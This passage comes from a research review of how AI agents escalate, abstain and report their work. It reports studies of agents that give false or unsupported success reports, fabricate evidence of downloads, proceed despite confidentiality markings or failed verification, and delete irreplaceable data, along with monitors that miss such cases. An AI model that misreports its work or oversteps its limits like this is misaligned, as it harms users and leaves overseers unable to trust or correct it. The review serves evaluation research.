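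### Whether agents notice the problem

In 97 of the pairs, the reason to abstain appears only during the work, such as when a required tool fails, two records conflict, or a document turns out to be confidential. Liu and colleagues checked all 1,637 should-abstain runs of this kind. The agent abstained in 62.6% of them. In 27.6%, the problem appeared in a tool result and the agent proceeded anyway. In 8.6%, the agent never came across the problem, and in 1.2% it acted before the problem could appear.

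In 74% of the failed runs, the agent had received the relevant information before the failure. Liu and colleagues conclude that when agents fail to stop, they usually know of a reason to stop but don't act on it. But their analysis shows only that the information was in a tool result. The agent may have missed it or not realised that it mattered.

Some of the runs they describe do support their conclusion. GPT-5.4 opened a file marked confidential and embargoed, noted the markings in its output, and analysed the contents anyway. In another task, the user wanted a booking cancelled only if a verification tool approved it, but the tool kept returning errors. GPT-5.5 tried the tool five times, then cancelled the booking. The repeated attempts are hard to explain unless GPT-5.5 had detected that the verification had failed.

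A task involving health data suggests the opposite. Two GPS records placed a user about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and the agent was supposed to notice that this was impossible on foot. None of the tested models raised the problem, and some relied on a tool that had checked only whether the timestamps matched. The models seem to have been unaware of the problem, but the test is also questionable. Travelling 7 km in ten minutes requires a speed of 42 km/h, which is normal in a car, so the explanation that the user was "likely in transit" was not absurd.

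Agents abstained much more often when a required tool failed than when evidence conflicted. If we count only pairs in which a model passed the should-act version, to exclude tasks it couldn't do anyway, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 abstained every time a required tool failed, but only 38% and 28% of the time when evidence conflicted. Across all 17 models, the averages were about 76% for tool failures and 32% for conflicts. Too little searching can't explain the gap for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, because they almost always retrieved the relevant information. A general unwillingness to stop can't explain it either, because they stopped reliably after tool failures. A failed tool returns an explicit error message, but an agent can see a conflict only by comparing two records. The agents may have missed many of the conflicts, or noticed them but not considered them serious enough to stop.

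The conclusion about compliance is therefore well supported for some individual runs but not for the 27.6% as a whole. Liu and colleagues don't report how often agents mentioned the problem before proceeding. A further test would be to pause each run after the tool result and ask a copy of the agent whether anything it had read was a reason to stop. If the copy identified the problem and the original proceeded, lack of awareness would be an unlikely explanation.

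### Acting without decisive evidence

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to check several records before taking an action such as issuing a refund. In 43 cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. For a refund, this might be the record showing that a customer was charged twice.

Lin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in agent software associated with its model family. When the record was withheld, the share of runs in which the agents acted fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 47% to 53% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, it had called the tool that normally supplies it. The researchers caution that this call doesn't prove the agent noticed the record was missing. DeepSeek called the tool an average of 2.6 times per run when the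 record was missing and 1.1 times otherwise, which suggests that it often noticed something was wrong, although the 2.6 average includes runs in which it then stopped.

The researchers also varied what they told the agents, while keeping the record unavailable. The table shows how many of the 43 cases each agent acted in.

| | Record withheld | Relevant tool results collected for the agent | Requester says the record is satisfactory | General warning about missing evidence |
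|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 | 18 | 6 | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 | 13 | 6 | 21 |

Surprisingly, all three agents acted much less often when the requester gave the assurance. If an agent had known that the record was missing and been willing to proceed anyway, the assurance should have made it more willing. The mention of the record may have made the agents notice that they had never seen it. That would support the explanation that they originally failed because they didn't realize it was missing. They may also have found the unsupported claim suspicious. The general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

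The models could usually recognise that evidence was missing when someone gave them the available evidence and asked for a judgment. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues gave them a proposed action and asked whether to allow, block or defer it. A decisive record was missing in a third of the scenarios. GLM-5.2 was right in 95% of all scenarios and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 93%. Even if all their mistakes were in the scenarios with a missing record, they judged 85% and 79% of those correctly. The models therefore seem to struggle largely with applying this judgment during a task, when nobody asks for it.

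An agent that acts without a record may still be right. In the original version of each case, the record supported the action, so an agent that assumed the missing record was satisfactory could have been right about the facts. Lin and colleagues treat the action as unsupported either way. Their experiment measures whether agents act without sufficient evidence, which differs slightly from whether they proceed when failure is nearly certain.

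The withheld-record experiment didn't include the study's strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main test of single actions, all the evidence was available, and the researchers recorded whether agents gathered it before acting. Among runs with an attempted action, Opus 5 in Claude Code acted too early in 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex did so in 46%. Stronger models can also act before they have the evidence, but these results don't show what they would do if they looked for a record and couldn't find it.

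### Instructions for robots

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that plan a robot's actions recognise instructions they shouldn't carry out. Each model received a photograph of a scene and an instruction, such as to fetch an object that wasn't there or put a keyboard inside a cup. The models should have abstained or asked for clarification on all 6,069 instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so most often, at 39.0%, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, did so 16.5% of the time. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning made the models abstain less often.

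The six models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned a missing object, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. The lower rate doesn't necessarily show poor judgment, because failure is far from certain in such cases. If a user asks for "the wooden block" and there are several, any of them might do, and a wrong choice may be easy to correct. Even when an object isn't in the photograph, a robot might reasonably look for it before asking.

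Models abstained far more often when the prompt presented abstaining as a valid response and included examples. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 93.6%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.6%. But Yeke and colleagues didn't include matching instructions that the robot should follow, so a model that refused every instruction would score 100%. The gain could therefore come from better judgment or from refusing nearly everything. The drop in Opus 4.7's paired accuracy under stricter instructions makes the second explanation a real concern.

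### Risks of 30% or 60%

Most of these tests either compare near-certain failure with a clear case or include only tasks on which the agent should escalate, so even a perfect score would reveal little about an agent's escalation threshold. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that an error carries a penalty of 4 and a question a penalty of 1. Proceeding then has an expected penalty of 1.2 at a 30% risk of failure and 2.4 at a 60% risk, so the agent should ask in both cases. An agent that asks only when the risk is above 90% would wrongly proceed in both, but it could pass every test in which the risk is close to zero or 100%.

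Poor scores also don't show whether an agent would ask when failure is less certain. An agent may overlook deliberately omitted information because it is confident in a wrong assumption, but still ask when it recognises a 30% risk of failure. Another may ask after every error message but never when it has ordinary doubts about its own work.

Researchers could create intermediate risks of failure by leaving out a fact that an agent can guess with known odds. Suppose a request for "last year's sales" could mean the calendar year or the financial year, and the company's records show that 70% of similar requests meant the calendar year. If the test uses the same proportions, an agent that always assumes the calendar year will fail at least 30% of the time. Varying the proportions would show at what risk each agent starts to ask. HiL-Bench excludes such cases because its blockers must be practically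 impossible to guess.

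## Unflagged failures on long tasks

An agent that hasn't asked for help during a task can still escalate in its final report by telling the user that the work is unfinished or may be wrong. The user can then fix it or give the task to someone else. If the agent reports that everything went well, the user has little reason to check.

A failed task is a false success if the agent reports it as completed, and an honest failure if the agent admits that it couldn't do the task or hands it over. For example, an airline's agent produces a false success if it tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to her card when the database shows no refund. If it said "I'm unable to process this refund" instead, that would be an honest failure.

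An agent that falsely reports success may be making an honest mistake. For example, it may have misread a tool's output and believe it issued a refund. It may also have doubts that it leaves out. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Or the agent may know that it failed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that created a file themselves and presented it as one they had downloaded. More accurate self-assessment could prevent mistaken reports but not knowingly false ones. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what the agent had seen before it wrote the report.

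### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench, in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The eight models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A run succeeds if it leaves the system in the correct state, whatever the agent tells the customer. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) were false successes, 753 (44%) were honest failures and 361 (21%) were unclear.

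| | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Customers don't know which runs failed, so the important rate for them is the share of success claims that are false. If all the successful runs also ended with such a claim, about 12% of the claims were false in the airline and retail domains, and 0.4% in telecom.

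The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 30% to 35% for the two Claude models and 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The comparison between models is rough because it combines the three domains, so a model that failed mainly on telecom tasks would show a lower share than one that failed mainly on retail tasks.

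To label the failures, Advani searched each closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set contained phrases used to report completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set". The second contained phrases used to report failure or hand over the task, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" or "shall I proceed". Advani counted a message as a false success if it had phrases from only the first set, an honest failure if it had phrases from only the second, and unclear if it had both or neither.

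To check the labels, people read 200 of the labelled runs in full. They agreed with 92 of the 100 "false success" labels and 91 of the 100 "honest failure" labels, but they didn't check any of the unclear runs. If all the unclear runs were false successes, the overall share of false successes would be 56% instead of 36%.

The phrases also make both categories broader than their names suggest. An agent might change a flight correctly, refund the wrong amount, and write that the flight "has been changed". The failed run counts as a false success even though that statement is true. A conversation that stops at "shall I proceed?" counts as an honest failure, although the agent has only told the customer that the work isn't finished yet.

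### The low rate in telecom

The low rate of false success in the telecom tasks may be due to the simulated customer, who can also act on the system and check its state. If the agent wrongly announces that it has fixed the problem, the customer can reply that it hasn't. The agent then gets another chance, and the run may end in a real success or a handover. The failure rates fit this explanation, since agents failed 11% of the telecom tasks and 22% of the others. If the explanation is right, the low rate of false success doesn't mean that the agents were more honest.

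However, telecom is the only domain of this kind, and it differs from the others in more than the customer's role. The agent troubleshoots a device rather than, say, changing a booking, and failures may be more obvious to the agent as well as the customer. Advani therefore treats the effect of the customer's check as a hypothesis.

The choice of phrases probably explains little of the gap. Several phrases mention refunds, bookings and orders, so they could miss claims of success in telecom. But a missed claim would normally lead to a run being classified as unclear, and 79% of the telecom failures contained an explicit sign of failure or handover. A better test would run the same telecom tasks with customers who can't check the system.

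### Explicit reports of success or failure

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. The agents reported success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status (75.8%).

This rate doesn't describe current agents, because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all far behind today's best. It also covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two wrote "success" whenever they finished, so their status was not a judgment of their work. The two designs it covers stopped without writing any status in 1,042 runs. If all of those runs failed too, false successes made up 49% of the failures.

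Advani's counts imply that a report of success was weak evidence that a run had succeeded. Agents of the two designs reported success in 2,014 runs but had succeeded in only 589 of them, or 29%, barely above their 24% success rate across all runs with a status. All 454 reports of failure were correct, so a user could have trusted them, but the agents reported failure in only about a quarter of the runs that failed.

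False success was most common on the easiest tasks, making up 88% of failures with a status, compared with 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents averaged 23 app calls before falsely claiming success and 37 before admitting failure. The agents that falsely claimed success may have stopped as soon as the task looked finished.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent that doesn't notice its mistake can't report it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 2,518 runs: 1,851 of computer use through a terminal, 565 of software engineering and 102 of scientific data analysis. The software and computer-use agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, meaning a decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led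 away from a solution.

In the failed software runs that Rahman and colleagues released as a benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 14, and the median run had 23 steps. In computer use, the first mistake typically came earlier, at step 7 of 24, so the agent often had most of the run left to notice that something was wrong.

Agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs with a marked first mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, they never acknowledged the mistake in their reasoning. When they did, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. Agents caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

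Software agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test can make a software agent revise its code even if it never identifies its mistake, and a passing test confirms the repair. Computer-use agents had less feedback of this kind, so they often detected that something was wrong but didn't find a fix.

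Within each domain, agents that noticed their mistake were hardly more likely to succeed than those that didn't. In software, both groups succeeded 76% of the time. In computer use, the success rate was 18% for agents that noticed and 16% for the rest. Noticing may still help, since the mistakes agents notice may be more serious and so harder to repair. The measure is also uncertain, because a language model judged from the agent's visible reasoning whether it had noticed. Rahman and colleagues describe these results as directional.

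A computer-use agent that notices a mistake but can't fix it can still tell the user, and it should hand the task over. Rahman and colleagues don't report how many of these agents told the user.

They do report that about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs were "silent", which is different from false success. A run is silent if its last step looks correct on its own, whatever the agent tells the user. The figure also includes failed runs in which the annotators marked no step as wrong, which are silent by definition and make up about 43% of all failed runs. Without them, roughly 70% of the remaining failed runs would be silent.

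An agent can also complete its task but do damage that the user needs to know about. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then completed its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs involved an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. A report saying only that such a task was complete would be true but would omit the destructive action, which is the most important thing for the user to know.

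### Claims that contradict the agent's own record

The clearest evidence about what an agent knew comes from comparing its report with what it had already done and seen. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The coding agents could try their work on a few sample cases, and the researchers later tested it on hidden ones. In two of the three kinds of task, the researchers also compared each coding agent's final report with its actions, its files and the feedback it had received.

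Of 61 final reports, 40 claimed completion and 21 admitted partial completion or failure. The records contradicted nine of the 40 claims (23%) and none of the 21 admissions. With only 21 admissions, finding no contradictions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13% among them.

The nine contradictions don't include every false report of success, because a claim wasn't counted as contradicted just because the built agent failed the hidden cases. In 11 of the runs that built an agent from scratch, the built agent's last score on the sample cases was at least 90 out of 100, but these built agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A coding agent that reported success after seeing such a high score was mistaken, but its report didn't contradict anything it had seen.

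Even the contradicted reports differ in how much the agent must have known. Six of them came from runs in which a coding agent built another agent from scratch. In four of these, the coding agent claimed that its code worked but had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, said that a file worked although it differed from every version it had tested. The claim was unsupported, but GPT-5.6 Sol may have believed that its last changes were harmless, and the code could still have worked.

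The other two reports contradicted feedback that the agent had already received. Qwen3.6 described its web-research agent as complete and validated, with all citations resolving. One round earlier, it had learned that both sample cases scored 5 out of 100 and had no matching citations. It may have forgotten the feedback or failed to connect it with the report, but it had the information, as did the agents that retrieved a reason to stop and carried on regardless.

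Some of the agents that the coding agents delivered also made false claims. In a third kind of task, which involved adding features to existing products, each delivered agent was tested on six hidden inputs. Thirteen of the 33 agents reported at least one outcome that their own logs or results contradicted.

### Why judge models miss false successes

Companies often have a second model read an agent's run and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five judges on the customer-service runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, which Sonnet 4.5 achieved when the agent's closing message was removed. With the message included, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58. Also giving it the task's specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, raised that score only to 0.63.

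Advani's explanation is that the judges mistake confident language for evidence of completion. The judges were much more likely to consider a task complete when the agent said so, and they rated honest failures as more clearly failed than false successes. The second pattern persisted when Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests, the tool calls and the results, so confident language can't be the whole explanation. An agent that gives up often leaves an obvious gap in the record, but the record of a false success may contain all the usual steps with one wrong detail, which the judge can catch only by comparing each change with the request.

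The transcripts contain information that the judges did not use. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. Part of its advantage may come from the labels, since Advani used wording to select the false successes but not the real ones. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on one domain, airline or retail, and tested it on the other.

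Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with an AUROC of at most 0.54, but this test can't show whether they detect failure. It compared false successes with honest failures, so every run had failed. A perfect judge would have rated them all as failures, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Rahman and colleagues tested how well newer judges could tell whether a run contained a mistake. The table shows how often three of these judges flagged runs with a mistake and runs without one, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

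| | Software, with a mistake | Software, without | Computer use, with a mistake | Computer use, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 caught almost every flawed computer-use run, mainly because it flagged almost every run. Its F1 score was 87%, and flagging every run would have scored 86%. Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms on the software runs but missed two thirds of the flawed ones. No judge located the first mistake in more than a third of the flawed software or computer-use runs, so a reviewer who received a correct warning often still wouldn't know where to look.

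### Reports from newer models

Developers' own tests suggest that newer models misreport their work less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers coding tasks chosen to provoke false claims, such as claiming to have completed an action or check. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. These ratios don't show how common false reports are in ordinary use, because a fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%.

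OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehavior in 13.6% of Astra's responses and 19.5% of Sol's. Minor misbehavior includes overclaiming success but also other problems, so neither figure is a rate of false success. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information there. This could account for some of the difference. A mistaken report would be especially hard to catch this way, because the agent's reasoning would contain the same mistake.

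Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The drop is encouraging, but the rate depends on how the test cases were chosen, so it isn't comparable with Advani's 36%. Honesty also may not improve steadily with each release. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often complied when instructed in a system prompt to assert something it knew to be false.

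### Doubts about successful work

An agent could avoid false successes by ending every report with a warning that the work may be wrong, but its warnings would not distinguish failed work from successful work. To judge whether final reports track failure, we also need to know how often agents express doubt about work that succeeded. Advani labelled the closing messages of the failed customer-service runs but gives no such figure for the 8,146 successful ones.

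The rate at which agents expressed doubt or handed over in successful runs matters because successes were almost five times as common as failures. If the rate were 5%, there would be 407 false alarms alongside the 753 failures that agents flagged, and 65% of warnings would come from failed runs. At 20%, there would be 1,629 false alarms, and only 32% of warnings would come from failed runs. For comparison, 18% of all runs failed.

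The AppWorld agents raised no false alarms in the runs with a status, but they could only choose between "success" and "fail". An agent that writes free text can complete a task and still mention that it didn't test one part. That warning can be useful even if the work turns out to be correct.

The customer-service runs are public, so researchers could measure the missing rate by labelling the closing messages of the successful runs. They would have to separate real doubts about the work from correct refusals, and searching for phrases wouldn't be enough. For example, if an airline's rules forbid a refund, the agent should refuse it, and its message may well contain "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

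## Methods for tying escalation more closely to failure

Telling an agent to be careful can make it escalate more, but a useful method must add more escalations on tasks the agent would fail than on tasks it would complete. Some methods correct the agent's estimates of how likely it is to fail when they are too high or too low overall, while others make those estimates better at distinguishing failures from successes. Other methods adjust the escalation threshold or make the agent act on its estimates.

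### Correcting overconfident estimates

When Kaddour and colleagues told the assessor to look for bugs, its estimates for finished patches fell. An equal drop for working and failing patches would have corrected the overall level of the estimates without better separating the two groups, so the researchers compared the average drop in each group.

| | Drop for working patches | Drop for failed patches | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, search for bugs |
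|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction had about the same effect as subtracting 12 points from every estimate. It may have helped the other two models recognise bad patches, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high on average, and each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

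The share of failed patches that got an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. An agent that escalates when its estimate is below 70% would therefore escalate 55% of its failures instead of 28%. Kaddour and colleagues don't report how many working patches it would also escalate.

Recalibration lowers estimates with less computation. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts each estimate into a corrected probability. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it cut the calibration error of the standard review from 0.42 to 0.01, while the search for bugs had an error of 0.30. They don't say which tasks they used to fit the curve. With 100 test tasks and a success rate of 35%, the observed success rate would typically differ from the true one by about 0.04 by chance alone. An error of only 0.01 therefore suggests that the fitting and test tasks overlapped. If they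 did, the result shows little about how well the method works on new tasks.

Even a correction that worked on new tasks would leave the AUROC at 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates would be close to 35%, so an agent with a threshold of 75% would escalate nearly every task.

Combining the estimates made before and after an attempt might improve the ranking. Taking the higher of the two gave an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.65 for Claude, but only 0.51 for Gemini. It also increased overconfidence, which recalibration could remove. This was the best of three combinations tested on the same 100 tasks, so some of the gain may be luck.

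### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can change the estimates themselves. Kaddour and colleagues cite Damani, Puri and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which adds calibration to the reward. If a model earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, its stated confidence makes no difference to its reward. A simple remedy is to subtract the squared error of the confidence, as in the Brier score. If the model's true chance of success is p and it states c, its average reward is

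p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)².

One method gives a model 1 point for success and 0 for failure, then subtracts a penalty equal to the squared difference between that score and the model's stated chance of success. The expected reward is highest when the stated chance equals the true one. A model with a 60% chance of success earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%. The reward for success has to stay, because with the penalty alone a model could get a perfect score by failing on purpose and stating 0%.

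The same reward also favours discrimination, meaning that the model gives lower chances of success to tasks it is more likely to fail. Suppose half the tasks have a 20% chance of success and half have an 80% chance. A model that reports these chances receives an average reward of 0.34, while one that always reports 50% is calibrated but receives only 0.25. Neither is rewarded for escalating, however, so a model trained this way might still not use its better estimates when deciding whether to escalate.

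Other training methods reward the decision to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) reports that Suri and colleagues used a certainty-weighted reward in SAGE-Agent, which raised a 3-billion-parameter model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

### Stating the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to change models' escalation thresholds by telling them that a wrong decision is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% accuracy the best threshold. The prompt also included the accuracy signal described earlier. The table shows how often models chose correctly, by escalating when that accuracy was below 75% and going ahead when it was above.

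| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, reasoning off or minimal | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both changes. With reasoning but no costs, it made better predictions but escalated too little. GPT-5-mini benefited from each change separately, perhaps because it still reasons a little at its lowest reasoning setting. Part of the improvement comes from the added information, since the 75% threshold can't be worked out without the costs.

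DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that converted the accuracy in the prompt to an error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. For an accuracy of 91% and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, which is below 1, so the model should go ahead. The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, with cost ratios from 2 to 50.

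The researchers tested the model on four datasets with three ways of wording the costs. It chose correctly every time in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other. It was also perfect on film preferences, which its training had left out. This shows that a small model can learn to apply the cost rule to an accuracy figure in its prompt and use the same procedure on a new kind of task. But a short program could do the same arithmetic, much as RiskEval's imposed rule did with stated confidence. The result doesn't show that the model can predict its own failures, because the accuracy figure came from outside the model and described a whole group of cases.

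Without the accuracy figure, the share of correct choices fell to 84.7% on bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly.

A score of 84% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could score at least 83% without using any information about the cases. If it always assumed an accuracy of 80%, it would go ahead at cost ratios of 2 and 4, and escalate at 8, 10, 20 and 50. Those choices would be right at every ratio except possibly 4, as long as the true accuracy was always between 50% and 87.5%. At a ratio of 4, where a good estimate matters most, the fine-tuned model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had corrected the model's threshold and how it acted on its estimates, but the model still lacked a good estimate of its accuracy.

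### Asking about incomplete requests

To separate doubts about the request from doubts about the next action, Matsnev had agents rate how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, before choosing each action. They then rated their confidence in the action. Agents had to ask for clarification if the first rating was 0.5 or higher.

Matsnev tested this in a simulated shop and a simulated household with GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Half of the requests lacked a detail, such as a product's color, that the agent could get by asking. The average F1 for asking about incomplete requests was 0.46 in the shop and 0.68 in the household, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 for agents that gave only a single confidence score.

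However, an agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67, because its precision would be 50% and its recall 100%. F1 also doesn't count the complete requests on which an agent correctly chose not to ask. Agents made the right choice on an average of 49% of requests in the shop and 68% in the household, compared with 50% for an agent that always asked. The separate ratings therefore helped agents recognise incomplete requests in the household, but in the shop their choices were no better than chance.

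DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate in the household fell from 54% to 23%. One possible reason is that it asked about roughly 64% of complete requests, up from 43%. Across all of Matsnev's tests, including standard ones without missing details, average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev thinks the extra ratings use up reasoning the agents need for the task, but with about 2,500 runs per method, a drop this small could be due to chance.

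Recognising incomplete requests also differs from predicting failure. With separate ratings, the agents still failed between 81% and 96% of the shop tasks. Even if they had judged perfectly which requests were incomplete, they would have failed many tasks without asking a question.

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 32B to ask about blockers. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had asked about. The reward didn't depend on completing the task.

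With these rewards, a useful question on a task with four blockers earns 0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end, while a wasted one loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the chance of hitting a new blocker is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A user who minds interruptions more would want a larger penalty for wasted questions.

Trinh and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Both versions asked more precise questions, resolved more blockers and solved more tasks. Each also improved on the kind of task it hadn't trained on, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone.

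The transfer is encouraging, but every training task contained several blockers, so the model may have learned partly that there is always something to ask. The improvement in precision suggests that it didn't just ask more questions at random. Paired tasks like those in *AgentAbstain* would test whether it can also refrain from asking.

*Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) fine-tuned a code model on examples of clarification. The model then asked questions in 63.6% of cases, and its "good question rate" of 51.9% was more than double that of the baseline models. But all the problems in the benchmark needed clarification, so these results don't show whether the model asks less often when a problem is clear.

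Other methods try to choose better questions without training the model. Edwards and Schuster's Ask-or-Assume (2026) lets the model judge whether it needs to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), this approach often misses necessary questions. *CONTRA* instead looks for questions whose answers would change what the code does. Limited to five questions, it had a higher F1 than Ask-or-Assume and two other methods, for agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *CONTRA*'s approach fits the cost rule well, since an answer that wouldn't change what the code does can't prevent a failure.

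### Handing over in the middle of an answer

Instead of relying on the agent to ask, a program can monitor a small model's work and pass the task to a larger one. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when it should do so. The program keeps a running estimate b of the chance that the small model's finished answer will be right. After each token it observes a signal e, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, and updates the odds of success:

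new odds = old odds × f₁(e)/f₀(e).

Here f₁(e) and f₀(e) are the frequencies of the signal in right and wrong answers. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, or odds of 3 to 2. If the first signal is three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, seeing it lowers the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of success. Because the program learns the frequencies from past answers, it doesn't have to assume that an uncertain token means a wrong answer. It does assume that the signals are independent once we know whether the answer will be right, which Shaikh acknowledges is false for real text.

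The program then compares costs. Let κ be the cost of another token from the small model, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer and q the larger model's chance of being right. Handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L on average. Finishing the answer costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L, where T − t is the number of tokens left. Handing over is therefore cheaper if

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

At the end of the answer, the last term is zero, so the formula matches the earlier threshold for a reviewer who can be wrong. In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, L is 1, κ is 0.002 and an answer has 40 tokens. The threshold is then 75% at the end and 83% at the first token. Because the estimate starts at 60%, this rule hands over 62% of tasks at the first token.

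The rule hands over too early because it ignores the option to wait. Another token costs only 0.002 and may show whether the answer is going well. To include this option, let V_t(b) be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards:

V_t(b) = the smaller of γ + (1 − q)L and κ + E[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1})],

where B_{t+1} is the estimate after the next signal and E means the average over possible signals. The program starts at the last token, where it knows the cost of each choice, and works backwards. In the simulation, this keeps the threshold between 2% and 8% until the last token, when it jumps to 75%. The small model gives up early only if it is almost certain to fail.

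With this schedule, 96.0% of final answers were right and the program handed over 40% of tasks. The simpler rule handed over 68% and got 93.4% right. But a well-chosen constant threshold got 95.8% right at about the same cost as the schedule, so the backward calculation added little.

Poor signals did far more damage than a simple threshold did. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing answers the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The handover rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, although the number of failures hadn't changed.

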